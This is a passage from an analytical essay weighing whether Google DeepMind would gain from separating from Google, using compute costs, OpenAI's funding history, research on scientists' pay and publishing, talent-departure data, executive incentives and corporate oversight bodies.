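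Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn about its plans from its orders (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To depend on them less, Anthropic has begun leasing equipment in data centres that other partners will run for it. The first leases will cost $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

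A separated DeepMind would face the same difficulties, but if it left on good terms, Google could agree to supply it with compute as part of the deal, as it has with Discovery Loop. Google has contracted to rent TPUs to Anthropic, a direct rival of its own lab, so a refusal to supply DeepMind is a smaller risk than it might seem. Google and DeepMind would find it harder to agree on price and on DeepMind's priority over other customers.

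### How the need for capital changed OpenAI

OpenAI first tried to operate without a parent company or shareholders. It announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015 but collected just over $130 million in donations, about what Google was spending on DeepMind every seven weeks. In 2017 its leaders concluded they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for compute, and began to discuss a for-profit company.

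They could not agree on who should control it. According to emails that OpenAI published in 2024, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. In early 2018 he suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, which would fund it as a "cash cow". Musk was suing OpenAI when it published the emails, so it had reason to choose ones that favoured its case. The Tesla plan would have turned OpenAI into a corporate lab, for much the same reason that DeepMind had sold itself to Google. The other founders refused, and Musk left the board.

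In 2019 OpenAI set up a company whose investors could make only a limited profit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Anything above that would go to the non-profit, which kept control. Few investments return that much, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world, which is what its founders had in mind.

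Microsoft first invested in OpenAI that July, and by 2023 it had promised a total of about $13 billion. OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's cloud, so it spent much of the money on Microsoft's compute. The arrangement gave OpenAI something close to the resources a parent company would provide, but left it with one main supplier, which was building competing products.

By 2024 OpenAI needed more money than this arrangement could provide. New investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap, and some set deadlines for the change. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. A few months earlier, OpenAI had proposed that the non-profit give up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California,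 who had the power to challenge the restructuring.

The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps and made the business a public benefit corporation. OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. In February 2026 Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $110 billion, valuing the company at $730 billion before the investment. Once they have paid in full, the new shares alone will reduce the Foundation's and Microsoft's stakes from just over a quarter to about 23% each, though the Foundation will still appoint the directors.

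OpenAI kept its charity in formal control, but only after two state officials got involved. It gave up its limit on profits because investors with enough money would not accept one. DeepMind's founders also considered a non-profit form. If they had become independent, they would very likely have faced the same demand once the pledged money ran out. OpenAI's history supports the worry about investors more than the case for a parent company, because a parent would have had no use for a charity.

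### Competing for chips inside Google

A parent company's wealth helps a lab's researchers only if the company lets them use it. Google needs its chips for Gemini and other products, for cloud customers, and for research that may never lead to a product. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and in May S&P Global noted that demand for some Google Cloud services was exceeding capacity. Alphabet's managers said earlier in 2026 that they expected just over half of the year's machine-learning compute to go to the cloud business. They have not published how they divide the rest between Gemini and open-ended research.

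The shortage raises the cost of research even for a company that owns its chips. Suppose an hour on a TPU costs Google $2 to provide and a cloud customer would pay $3 for it. (Both prices are invented.) If some machines are idle, an hour of research costs Google $2. If customers want every machine, the same hour costs Google the $3 it could have charged, even though its researchers never get a bill. Owning the chips therefore saves Google the least when demand is highest. When Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, it is deciding that Anthropic's money is worth more to it than its own lab's use of those machines.

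Open-ended research is in a weak position in this competition because nobody can say what it will earn. Alphabet's 2025 annual report describes its central AI research as work on advanced AI and on "developing the frontier models that serve our businesses". Google's product teams already had better access to resources after the 2023 merger. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous DeepMind engineer on what Google usually does when a model is late, as Gemini 3.5 Pro was in the summer of 2026. The engineer described a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities", but gave no figures. This response makes sense for a company that is behind on its main product, but it hurts anyone at the lab who is working on something else.

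A parent company can also have less reason than its lab to stay at the frontier. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could do very well in AI without having the best model, because it also owns the chips, the cloud and the applications. He thought having the best model was close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, Google has more money for frontier research than either of them but less need to spend it that way.

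### Research and products at OpenAI

Research and products also compete for compute at labs that have no parent company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in October 2025 that Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, decided the split, and that the process was full of "pain and suffering".

Research benefited from it for a time. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development and about $2 billion on running models for users. Most of the research money paid for experiments and unreleased models, and only a minority for the final training of models that OpenAI released. But these figures count an experiment that improves next year's ChatGPT as research, so they do not measure how much compute went to researchers who were not working toward a product. Research's share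 may also have changed a good deal since then, as the number of users has grown.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over the next four years, to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team for this under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

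The promise would have been weaker than it sounded even if OpenAI had kept it. It applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was growing very fast. If that meant the 0.2 gigawatts it had in 2023, a fifth would be 0.04 gigawatts, about 2% of what it had two years later. OpenAI also never said how it would measure the share or who would check. A promise of 20% of each year's compute, checked by an outside auditor, would have been far more useful to the team, though also far more expensive for OpenAI to keep.

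The team had no parent company above it, so the episode is evidence against the idea that independence protects research from products. But it also shows a weakness in the case for staying with a parent, because a team inside a company, such as Google DeepMind, cannot sue when the company takes its chips away. A separate company with a supply contract can, though a judgment two years later would do little to help a lab that had missed a generation of models.

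## Talent: pay, equity and the freedom to do research

No court can make a researcher stay at a lab the way it can make a supplier deliver chips. The case for separation depends on the assumption that DeepMind would retain more of its people if it were separate from Google, because it could offer them more research freedom and shares in their own lab. Economists know roughly how much salary scientists will give up for that freedom. The shares are harder to value because so much depends on what a researcher expects the lab to become.

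### What scientists give up in order to publish

If scientists like publishing, employers that allow it should be able to pay them less. This is hard to see in ordinary salary figures because the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong candidate can choose between $100,000 with permission to publish and $120,000 without it, while a weaker one can choose between $75,000 and $90,000. If the strong candidate takes the open job and the weaker one takes the secretive job, the open employer appears to pay $10,000 more. Yet either candidate would give up a sixth of the higher salary to publish.

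In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) avoided this problem by comparing the offers each person received. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first research post after a doctorate at leading universities and medical centres. The main sample was 164 offers to 66 people, each with more than one offer, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015). For every offer, Stern recorded the salary and whether the employer let its scientists publish, rewarded them for publishing, and let them continue their existing projects.

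When Stern compared offers made to different people, employers who allowed publication paid slightly more, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Among offers made to the same person, however, those employers paid about 17% less, a discount that economists usually round to 20%. The 17% comes from an estimate of −0.19 on the logarithm of salary, since *e*^(−0.19) is about 0.83. The discount was much the same when Stern excluded university jobs.

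By this estimate, a lab that restricts publication would have to raise pay by about a fifth (1 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 1.2) to stay as attractive as it was. For a researcher on $1 million a year, that is about $200,000.

In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need from companies with different publishing rules. The answers varied widely. Some would give up publishing for no extra pay, and a few seemed to regard it as a chore, but the abler scientists wanted more money to give it up. This suggests that a secretive lab can save money by hiring people who don't care about publishing, but risks missing some of the best researchers. However, young biologists of two decades ago may be a poor guide to senior AI researchers.

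The raise also depends on where else a researcher could work. Google does not have to pay extra to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are about as secretive, but it would have to pay extra to compete with a university or start-up that publishes freely.

### When an employer starts giving orders

Many researchers care more about choosing their projects than about publishing the results. In 2008, Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein built a model of that choice, starting from Stern's finding. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare work through the model.

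In the model, an idea has to pass through several stages before anyone can sell it. A scientist who works on it has a probability *p* of completing the present stage, and completing it is worth *Π*. Left alone, the scientist works on the idea with probability *α* and otherwise follows some other interest. An employer who insists on the idea gains (1 − *α*) × *p* × *Π*, but has to pay an extra (1 − *α*) × *z*, where *z* is what it takes to make up for abandoning a preferred project. The (1 − *α*) cancels, so the employer should give orders when

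*p* × *Π* > *z*

Suppose *p* is 10% and *z* is $1 million (both invented). If completing the stage is worth $5 million, the employer's expected gain from insisting is $500,000. That is less than the cost, so the employer does better to leave the scientist alone. If completing the stage is worth $500 million, the expected gain is $50 million, so the employer does better to insist.

Aghion and his colleagues were comparing universities with companies, but the rule fits DeepMind before and after ChatGPT fairly well. It also fits a lab with no parent company, because its managers would make the same calculation. In an extended version of the model, entirely new lines of research come only from scientists who are free to choose their own work, so an employer who starts directing research too early loses discoveries and never learns what they were.

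### What Zeki counted

The fullest figures on who has left DeepMind come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies, compiled from public information in August 2026. The analysis covers research scientists, several kinds of engineer and "members of technical staff", but excludes managers, executives and interns.

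In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, the steepest fall Zeki found at any major AI lab in any region. Of the people who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

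These numbers are less bad for DeepMind than they look. The ratio of arrivals to departures equals the growth rate divided by the departure rate, plus one, so it depends heavily on how fast a lab is growing. If two labs each lose 10% of their staff a year, but one grows by 20% and the other by 150%, their ratios are 3 and 16, even though they are equally good at keeping people. Zeki put annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at roughly 152% for Anthropic, 97% for OpenAI and 27% for DeepMind. The starting date also matters, because the first ratio is too high if Zeki counted the Brain researchers who came with the April 2023 merger as new arrivals.

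The European figure is DeepMind's share of hires in a growing market. If total hires had grown about 2.6 times, that share would have fallen as far with no change in the number of people DeepMind hired.

Zeki also reported a net loss of expertise in language models and systems that handle images and sound. These specialists made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. But if DeepMind hired two people for each one it lost over that period, about 31 of these specialists joined for every 19 who left, so their number grew even though their share of the staff fell.

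Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Zeki Data (2025) does not publish the dataset it described as the most accurate of its kind "ever created". Public profiles also miss people who don't list their jobs online. However, an older count by the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported by Fortune (2025), points in the same direction. It found almost eleven engineers moving from DeepMind to Anthropic for each one who went the other way. The ratio for moves from OpenAI to Anthropic was eight to one, even though OpenAI had no parent company.

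Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that DeepMind's talent losses coincided with its stricter publication rules. They also coincided with the merger with Brain, the turn to Gemini and the rise of Anthropic, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the rules caused them. DeepMind has been gaining ground in robotics and in machine learning for science, which the embargo on generative AI papers affects much less. This pattern is consistent with the rules driving people out, but also with competitors mostly wanting people who could build language models.

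Freedom to publish was probably not the main reason researchers left, since at least 60% of them went to three companies that also keep their best methods secret. Some may have expected more freedom for a particular kind of work, as Carlini did for security research, but most researchers whose priority was publishing would have chosen other employers.

### Silver, Shazeer and Jumper

Three of the best-known researchers to leave in 2026 went to quite different places. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. He left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round at a valuation of $5.1 billion.

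Noam Shazeer, one of the eight inventors of the Transformer, helped build Google's chatbot LaMDA. He left when Google was slow to release it and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license that company's technology and bring him back with part of his team. In June 2026, less than two years after he returned, he announced that he was leaving again, as Reuters reported in *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026).

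John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, announced a day later that he was going to Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, his farewell thanked Hassabis for letting him lead the AlphaFold team six months after he finished his doctorate. A university would hardly have given someone so junior a team and computing budget of that size, so a corporate lab can offer a researcher unusual freedom when it chooses to.

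Neither Shazeer nor Jumper had publicly explained his decision to leave when Kahn (2026) considered their motives in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*. Both were probably very well paid already. Kahn, a journalist who had interviewed Jumper several times, doubted that Jumper would have left unless he thought the science would be better at Anthropic. If Kahn's impression of Jumper is right, a raise would not have kept him.

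### The end of the AlphaFold team

Jumper had already shifted his main focus away from proteins. Earlier in 2026, he and his colleague Jonas Adler had joined "Code Strike", a Google team trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the preceding year. Some went to Gemini projects, others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs. Adler and Alexander Pritzel, another member of the AlphaFold team, followed Jumper to Anthropic.

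Zeki found that 13 of 29 named authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper had left DeepMind. The Financial Times put the share at nearly a quarter, but it counted full-time DeepMind authors across the original AlphaFold papers. The two may also have differed on whether moving to Isomorphic Labs, another Alphabet company, counted as leaving.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science team, said it had organised its work around single great problems for nine years, but that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind now puts more effort into Gemini-based systems that help scientists with many problems and may eventually do some of the research themselves. The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* called this a bigger and vaguer goal than folding a protein.

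Biologists outside the company were less troubled. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group's earlier work helped lead to AlphaFold, asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold won, said that many related problems remain, such as predicting how a protein changes shape as it works. But independent groups have reproduced and extended AlphaFold, and he did not expect the break-up to slow them down.

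A university department might well have kept the team on those problems for another twenty years, though it is not obvious that this would have been a better use of the people. The move to Code Strike is harder to defend as science, because it took a Nobel laureate off a subject where he had few equals and moved him to one where Google was late. Anthropic, which had launched a product for biologists, could offer him work on his old subject again. Anthropic is a competitor with investors to satisfy, so commercial pressure evidently does not always pull a lab away from science.

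### The reasons staff gave

Current and former employees gave Nolan several explanations for the departures, and separation would affect each one differently. One was the appeal of stock in companies about to go public. "There's a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs," an employee said. Another was poaching by cash-rich competitors. That would continue whoever owned DeepMind, and a separated lab would have less money to respond with.

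People were also frustrated at having to catch up for the second time in four years, after Gemini fell behind its rivals in coding. A better model would end that frustration without any change of ownership, but ownership may have contributed to the delay. One engineer blamed it on Google's preoccupation with protecting its search traffic and beating ChatGPT at conversation while its rivals worked on coding. A lab without a search engine to protect might have noticed the importance of coding sooner.

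The same engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time, and said that people eventually burn out if they hear that it is always crunch time. That seems to be a consequence of the race, which the stand-alone labs are also in. A few people resigned over Google's military contracts.

The complaint most closely tied to the parent company is about the shift from science to Gemini. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab before 2023 found that "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". But they could have had much the same complaint at OpenAI, which was also a research lab before it had a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Google changed the job after people had accepted it, and those who valued the older lab have lost it. Researchers who joined later knew what to expect, so this cause of departures should fade as the older staff leave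 or get used to the change.

Google told Nolan that people often move between technology companies, and it pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work. It has also paid to keep researchers. Kahn describes special stock awards that become the employee's to keep sooner than usual, and an engineer told Nolan about large retention bonuses for some staff.

### Meta's offers

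Meta tested how far money alone can go. In the summer of 2025 it offered a small number of researchers some of the largest pay packages that any employee has received, though the figures vary in quality:

- Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had worked at the Allen Institute for AI, got about $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million of it in the first year. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) takes this from the New York Times.
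- Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's work on AI models, got a contract worth $200 million over several years, according to Bloomberg. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) set such sums against the $17.1 million that the median chief executive in the S&P index earned in 2024.
- Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly had an offer worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that account "inaccurate and ridiculous".
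- Three researchers from OpenAI's Zurich office supposedly got signing bonuses of $100 million. One of them, Lucas Beyer, called it "fake news".

OODA Loop's *Here’s What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent* cites a Wired report that Meta made at least ten very high offers to OpenAI staff, of up to $300 million over four years. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few leadership roles commanded such a premium. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, he also said that $100 million was some recruits' total pay, not a signing bonus. Much of the money was in Meta shares, so the offers would be worth less if the share price fell.

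Meta's offers succeeded in recruiting senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple and Google, and Meta was the second most common destination for people leaving DeepMind. Beyer and his two Zurich colleagues had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then, while OpenAI's stock was growing fast, to Meta.

But Meta also kept losing people. In June 2025, the investor Deedy Das said that several had left for OpenAI and Anthropic in a single week despite offers of more than $2 million a year, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Offering Up to Nine-Figure Pay for Researchers*. Das works for Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that competitors hired key employees away from Meta after its hiring spree. In 2025, the year of its record offers, Meta hired three people for each one who left, a ratio well below those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

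Stern's discount, a fifth of an ordinary salary, looks tiny beside these sums and makes no difference when one offer can be worth a hundred times another. But money matters less to people who already have plenty of it, so the few researchers every lab wants are probably the most able to insist on interesting work.

### The same grant in two companies

An employee at Alphabet gets shares in the whole company, which may rise only a little if its AI lab has a very good year. The value of stock in a stand-alone lab depends much more on how well the lab does.

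Suppose a researcher can choose $4 million of stock in either Alphabet or a stand-alone lab. The invented figures below give the value of the grant four years later, after dilution from any new shares the lab issues.

| Invented outcome | Chance | Stand-alone lab's shares | Alphabet's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great success | 10% | $32 million | $8 million |
| Moderate success | 30% | $4 million | $5.2 million |
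| Disappointment | 60% | $0.6 million | $4 million |
| Average, weighted by chance | | $4.76 million | $4.76 million |

The averages are the same, and a cautious person would take the Alphabet shares. But only the lab's shares offer a chance of $32 million. A researcher who puts the chance of great success at 30% and of disappointment at 40% would value the lab's shares at about $11 million. People who choose to work at a lab are likely to believe in it, so a grant is often worth more to the recruit than it costs the company.

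The eightfold gain is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $1.5 trillion when it went public fourteen months later. But staff at a stand-alone lab may have to wait years for a chance to sell their shares, whereas Alphabet's staff can sell on any trading day.

A spun-off DeepMind could pay people in its own shares, but its high starting valuation would limit how much those shares could grow. If investors valued the new company at $800 billion, its value would have to reach $6.4 trillion for a share grant to grow eightfold. For the same growth, Silver's start-up would have to reach only about $41 billion. DeepMind's shares would probably track the lab's success better than Alphabet's do, but people hoping for a fortune would still have reason to join a smaller company. People like Silver, who want their own company, would leave anyway.

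Alphabet could also create shares in DeepMind without giving up control, but it would then have to persuade staff that the shares were fairly priced. DeepMind's main customer is Google, so Alphabet could make the lab look more or less valuable by changing what Google pays for Gemini. Outside investors would have a reason to argue about that price, and a full spin-off with a public listing would resolve the problem more fully. This is an advantage of separation, though a narrower one than its supporters might hope for.

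Stock also gives people a reason to stay only until they can sell it. Kahn suggests that Shazeer probably left after any obligation to stay had ended. Anthropic's staff now own shares with a public price, and new recruits can no longer join before the listing. The flow of people from DeepMind to Anthropic should slow in 2027 if the hope of a listing was the main draw, and continue much as before if the main draw was the science or the mood.

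Shares in a separated DeepMind would change its researchers' incentives as well as their pay. When a Google researcher publishes a valuable method, it costs Alphabet a little and hardly affects the value of the researcher's own stock. A researcher with most of their savings in DeepMind shares would lose far more if a competitor copied the method, and might welcome a six-month embargo on publishing it.

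## Leadership: who decides and what they are rewarded for

Shares in a separated DeepMind would change what both its researchers and its leaders want, and the leaders decide what the lab builds and keeps secret. The head of DeepMind now answers to the chief executive of a parent company. After a separation, the head would have to satisfy a board and investors, much like the founder of a stand-alone lab.

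### What each leader stands to gain

The head of a corporate lab can run it without outside customers. In the five years to 2024, DeepMind's British company recorded more than $7.8 billion of revenue, all of it from other parts of Google. This revenue is a poor measure of how well the lab's head is doing, because buyer and seller have the same owner. Google has to judge the head by other things, such as discoveries, prizes or, lately, the quality of Gemini.

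Hassabis had little need to make more money. He owned 21% of DeepMind when Google bought it, a stake worth about $137 million at the reported price. According to three people who knew of the effort, he made a Nobel Prize one of the lab's business objectives. He told staff to look for problems big enough to win one. The Star's opinion column *Nobel prizes give Google the glow it craves* (2024) put his target at three to five prizes in a decade. Google denies that a Nobel was ever an end in itself.

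Hassabis was less enthusiastic about revenue. Reuters reported that he had worked against some efforts that might have earned Alphabet money or improved its position in AI. DeepMind's trading project, for example, could have helped fund the independence he was seeking. It began in 2015 with talks with the asset manager BlackRock and grew to more than 20 researchers and engineers. In simulations its system sometimes beat the market, but Hassabis was more interested in other things and the project faded away.

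Around 2019 OpenAI offered Hassabis a joint venture. According to two people who knew about it, an OpenAI executive proposed at a dinner in Silicon Valley that whichever lab came close to AGI should tell the other, and that the two should then work together. OpenAI wanted to stop either lab from cutting corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to go on alone. His refusal is weaker evidence that he put science before revenue, because the offer concerned control as much as money, and a scientist who wants to make a great discovery can be as reluctant to share it as a businessman.

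Investors judge a parent company's chief executive every trading day. In December 2022 Alphabet's board awarded Pichai stock with a target value of $210 million over three years, and 60% of it depended on how Alphabet's shares performed against those of other large American companies. News about Gemini moves those shares. Fortune (2026) attributed their rise of about 65% in 2025 to Gemini 3 and a popular image generator. They fell more than 3% when Bloomberg reported that the next model was late, according to The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. DeepMind, by contrast, began work on protein folding in 2016, and Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize for it in 2024, more than two of Pichai's three-year award periods later.

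A founder's fortune usually depends on a single company. When Anthropic listed at a $1.5 trillion valuation, each 1% of its shares was worth $15 billion, and most of that would be lost if the lab fell far behind. This gives founders a reason to accept every contract, but they often have more power to refuse one than hired managers do. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, and OpenAI signed a similar deal. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, as Nolan recounts, and the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using its products. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, both independent of a parent company, had room to use their own judgment and made opposite decisions.

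### How Gemini fell behind

In November 2025, Google's arrangement looked like a success. Gemini 3 outperformed every rival model, and OpenAI declared an internal emergency. Hassabis said the company had "crossed the watershed moment" and, Fortune reported, described a return to Google's old habits of taking calculated risks and releasing products quickly.

The lead was brief, and by April 2026 Google's leaders were worried about its coding tools and were trying to unite several competing projects, according to Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026). That month Sergey Brin, who had come out of retirement to work on AI, told hundreds of employees that DeepMind had to move faster. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) adds that Brin has urged key staff to commit fully to Gemini. He and Page control most of the shareholders'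 votes, so neither the head of DeepMind nor Pichai could easily ignore him.

In May, Pichai promised to release Google's next major model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June. Google missed that date and two later ones, and never released the model. It had fallen short of Google's own coding goals, and The Next Web relayed one insider's account that a change in the training data had produced disappointing results. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports that half a dozen current and former employees blamed poor morale for part of the delay.

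### The reorganisation of 5 August

When Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman on 5 August 2026, Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers. Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu would run these as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news. The next day, staff learned at a company meeting that some teams would move out of DeepMind and into Google proper.

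The chairman of a listed company leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive. Hassabis has no such power over Kavukcuoglu, whom Pichai appointed. Pichai and Hassabis describe the new role as advising on models and research, alongside work on the wider consequences of AGI.

Power had been shifting from Hassabis to Kavukcuoglu for some time. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that Google had made Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, its chief AI architect in June 2025, reporting directly to Pichai. For fourteen months, he had therefore been able to report to Pichai without going through Hassabis. In his farewell memo, Hassabis wrote that Gemini had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while".

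Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the loss of a separate chief executive meant the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. But not everyone had found him a strong leader. An engineer who often saw Brin at work on Gemini could not remember seeing Hassabis in that part of the office, and a former employee described him as "known but not seen".

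Google denied that power was shifting to California. It told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, that he was regularly present there, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. It would not answer Reuters' questions about the structural changes. Both sides could be right, because Kavukcuoglu may leave researchers free to choose their methods while Pichai has more say over which problems they work on.

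### What Gemini 4 adds

Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, eight weeks after the reorganisation. At first only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported Google saying that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks, and said it would be "a massive catch-up" if developers found it as good as the scores suggested. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that Google was opening the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

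Gemini 4's quality was disputed from the first day. Some Google employees had told Bloomberg that the model's real-world performance did not always match its scores (Schoon, 2026, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*). Google called the report inaccurate, and its head of Gemini products told Mills that many employees relied on the model for their hardest coding and research problems.

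Eight weeks is a very short time in which to plan, train and test a frontier model, so the release is weak evidence that tighter integration works. Google had said before the reorganisation that it was training Gemini 4, and Hassabis mentioned the model in his farewell memo. Most of the credit probably belongs to the organisation as it was before Pichai changed it. The next major model, which Kavukcuoglu will have overseen from the start, should be a better test. Gemini 4 does count against the most pessimistic view of the departures, that Google had lost too many people to build a competitive model.

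### Two explanations for the delays

One explanation is that DeepMind was still too separate from Google's business. Under Hassabis it pursued a wider range of research than its rivals while also building the models that Google's products needed. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, wrote in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) that Google needed to catch up in coding, but that Hassabis thought other directions mattered more in the long run, such as world models, which learn how an environment behaves. If Shipper is right, a leader closer to Pichai will move people and chips to wherever Google is behind.

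The opposite explanation is that pressure for products drove out the people who could make them. Shazeer and Jumper left in June. Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's two original technical leads, left in August to start Discovery Loop. Peter Liu, a former Google employee, predicted that more would follow. If he is right, bringing DeepMind closer to Google will make the talent shortage worse, and the next model may be late too.

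The dates do not fit either explanation well. Google was already behind in coding in April, two months before Shazeer and Jumper left, so their departures cannot have caused the gap, though they are unlikely to have helped close it. DeepMind was also not especially separate from Google when the trouble began, since Google had merged it with Brain two years earlier. The engineer who traced the mistake to the summer of 2025 blamed a preoccupation with search and chat, which were priorities for the parent company at least as much as for the lab.

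The same organisation had produced Gemini 3. A more ordinary explanation is that Google spent too long on the wrong capability, as any lab might. Google did not attribute the leadership change to the delays, and perhaps the reorganisation was partly, as Hassabis described it, a scientist's decision to hand over work he no longer wanted to do.

### Who can refuse

Hassabis, Pichai and the founders of stand-alone labs want different things, but they all gain when their labs succeed and gain little by stopping them. Several companies have therefore set up bodies that are supposed to object, with formal powers that vary widely.

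| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's review panel, 2016–2018 | DeepMind | Nothing, though it could publish criticism |
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Google | Nothing |
| OpenAI's non-profit board in 2023 | The existing directors | Any major decision, and it could dismiss the chief executive |
| OpenAI Foundation, since October 2025 | The existing directors | The release of a model, through its safety committee; it can also replace the company's directors |
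| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, since 2023 | The existing trustees | No single decision directly, but it can elect a majority of the board |

DeepMind set up the health panel while working with British hospitals on Streams, an app that warned doctors about patients with kidney injuries. The nine members were unpaid and included the editor of *The Lancet*. They could question staff, inspect agreements and publish an annual report. In June 2018 they urged DeepMind Health to secure its separation from Alphabet more firmly. That November DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended. DeepMind said that hospitals would still control their patients' data, which may well have been true, but the move reduced the separation that the panel had wanted to strengthen.

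Google's advisory council lasted an even shorter time. In March 2019 the company named eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI and planned four meetings for the year. More than two thousand employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. The employees had no formal power over the council, but they had more influence over it than it would have had over Google's decisions.

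### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had the legal authority that these panels lacked. It controlled the whole organisation, and investors could not vote on its members. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. They said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned the same day.

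Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision just before the public did. It soon offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if most of them left.

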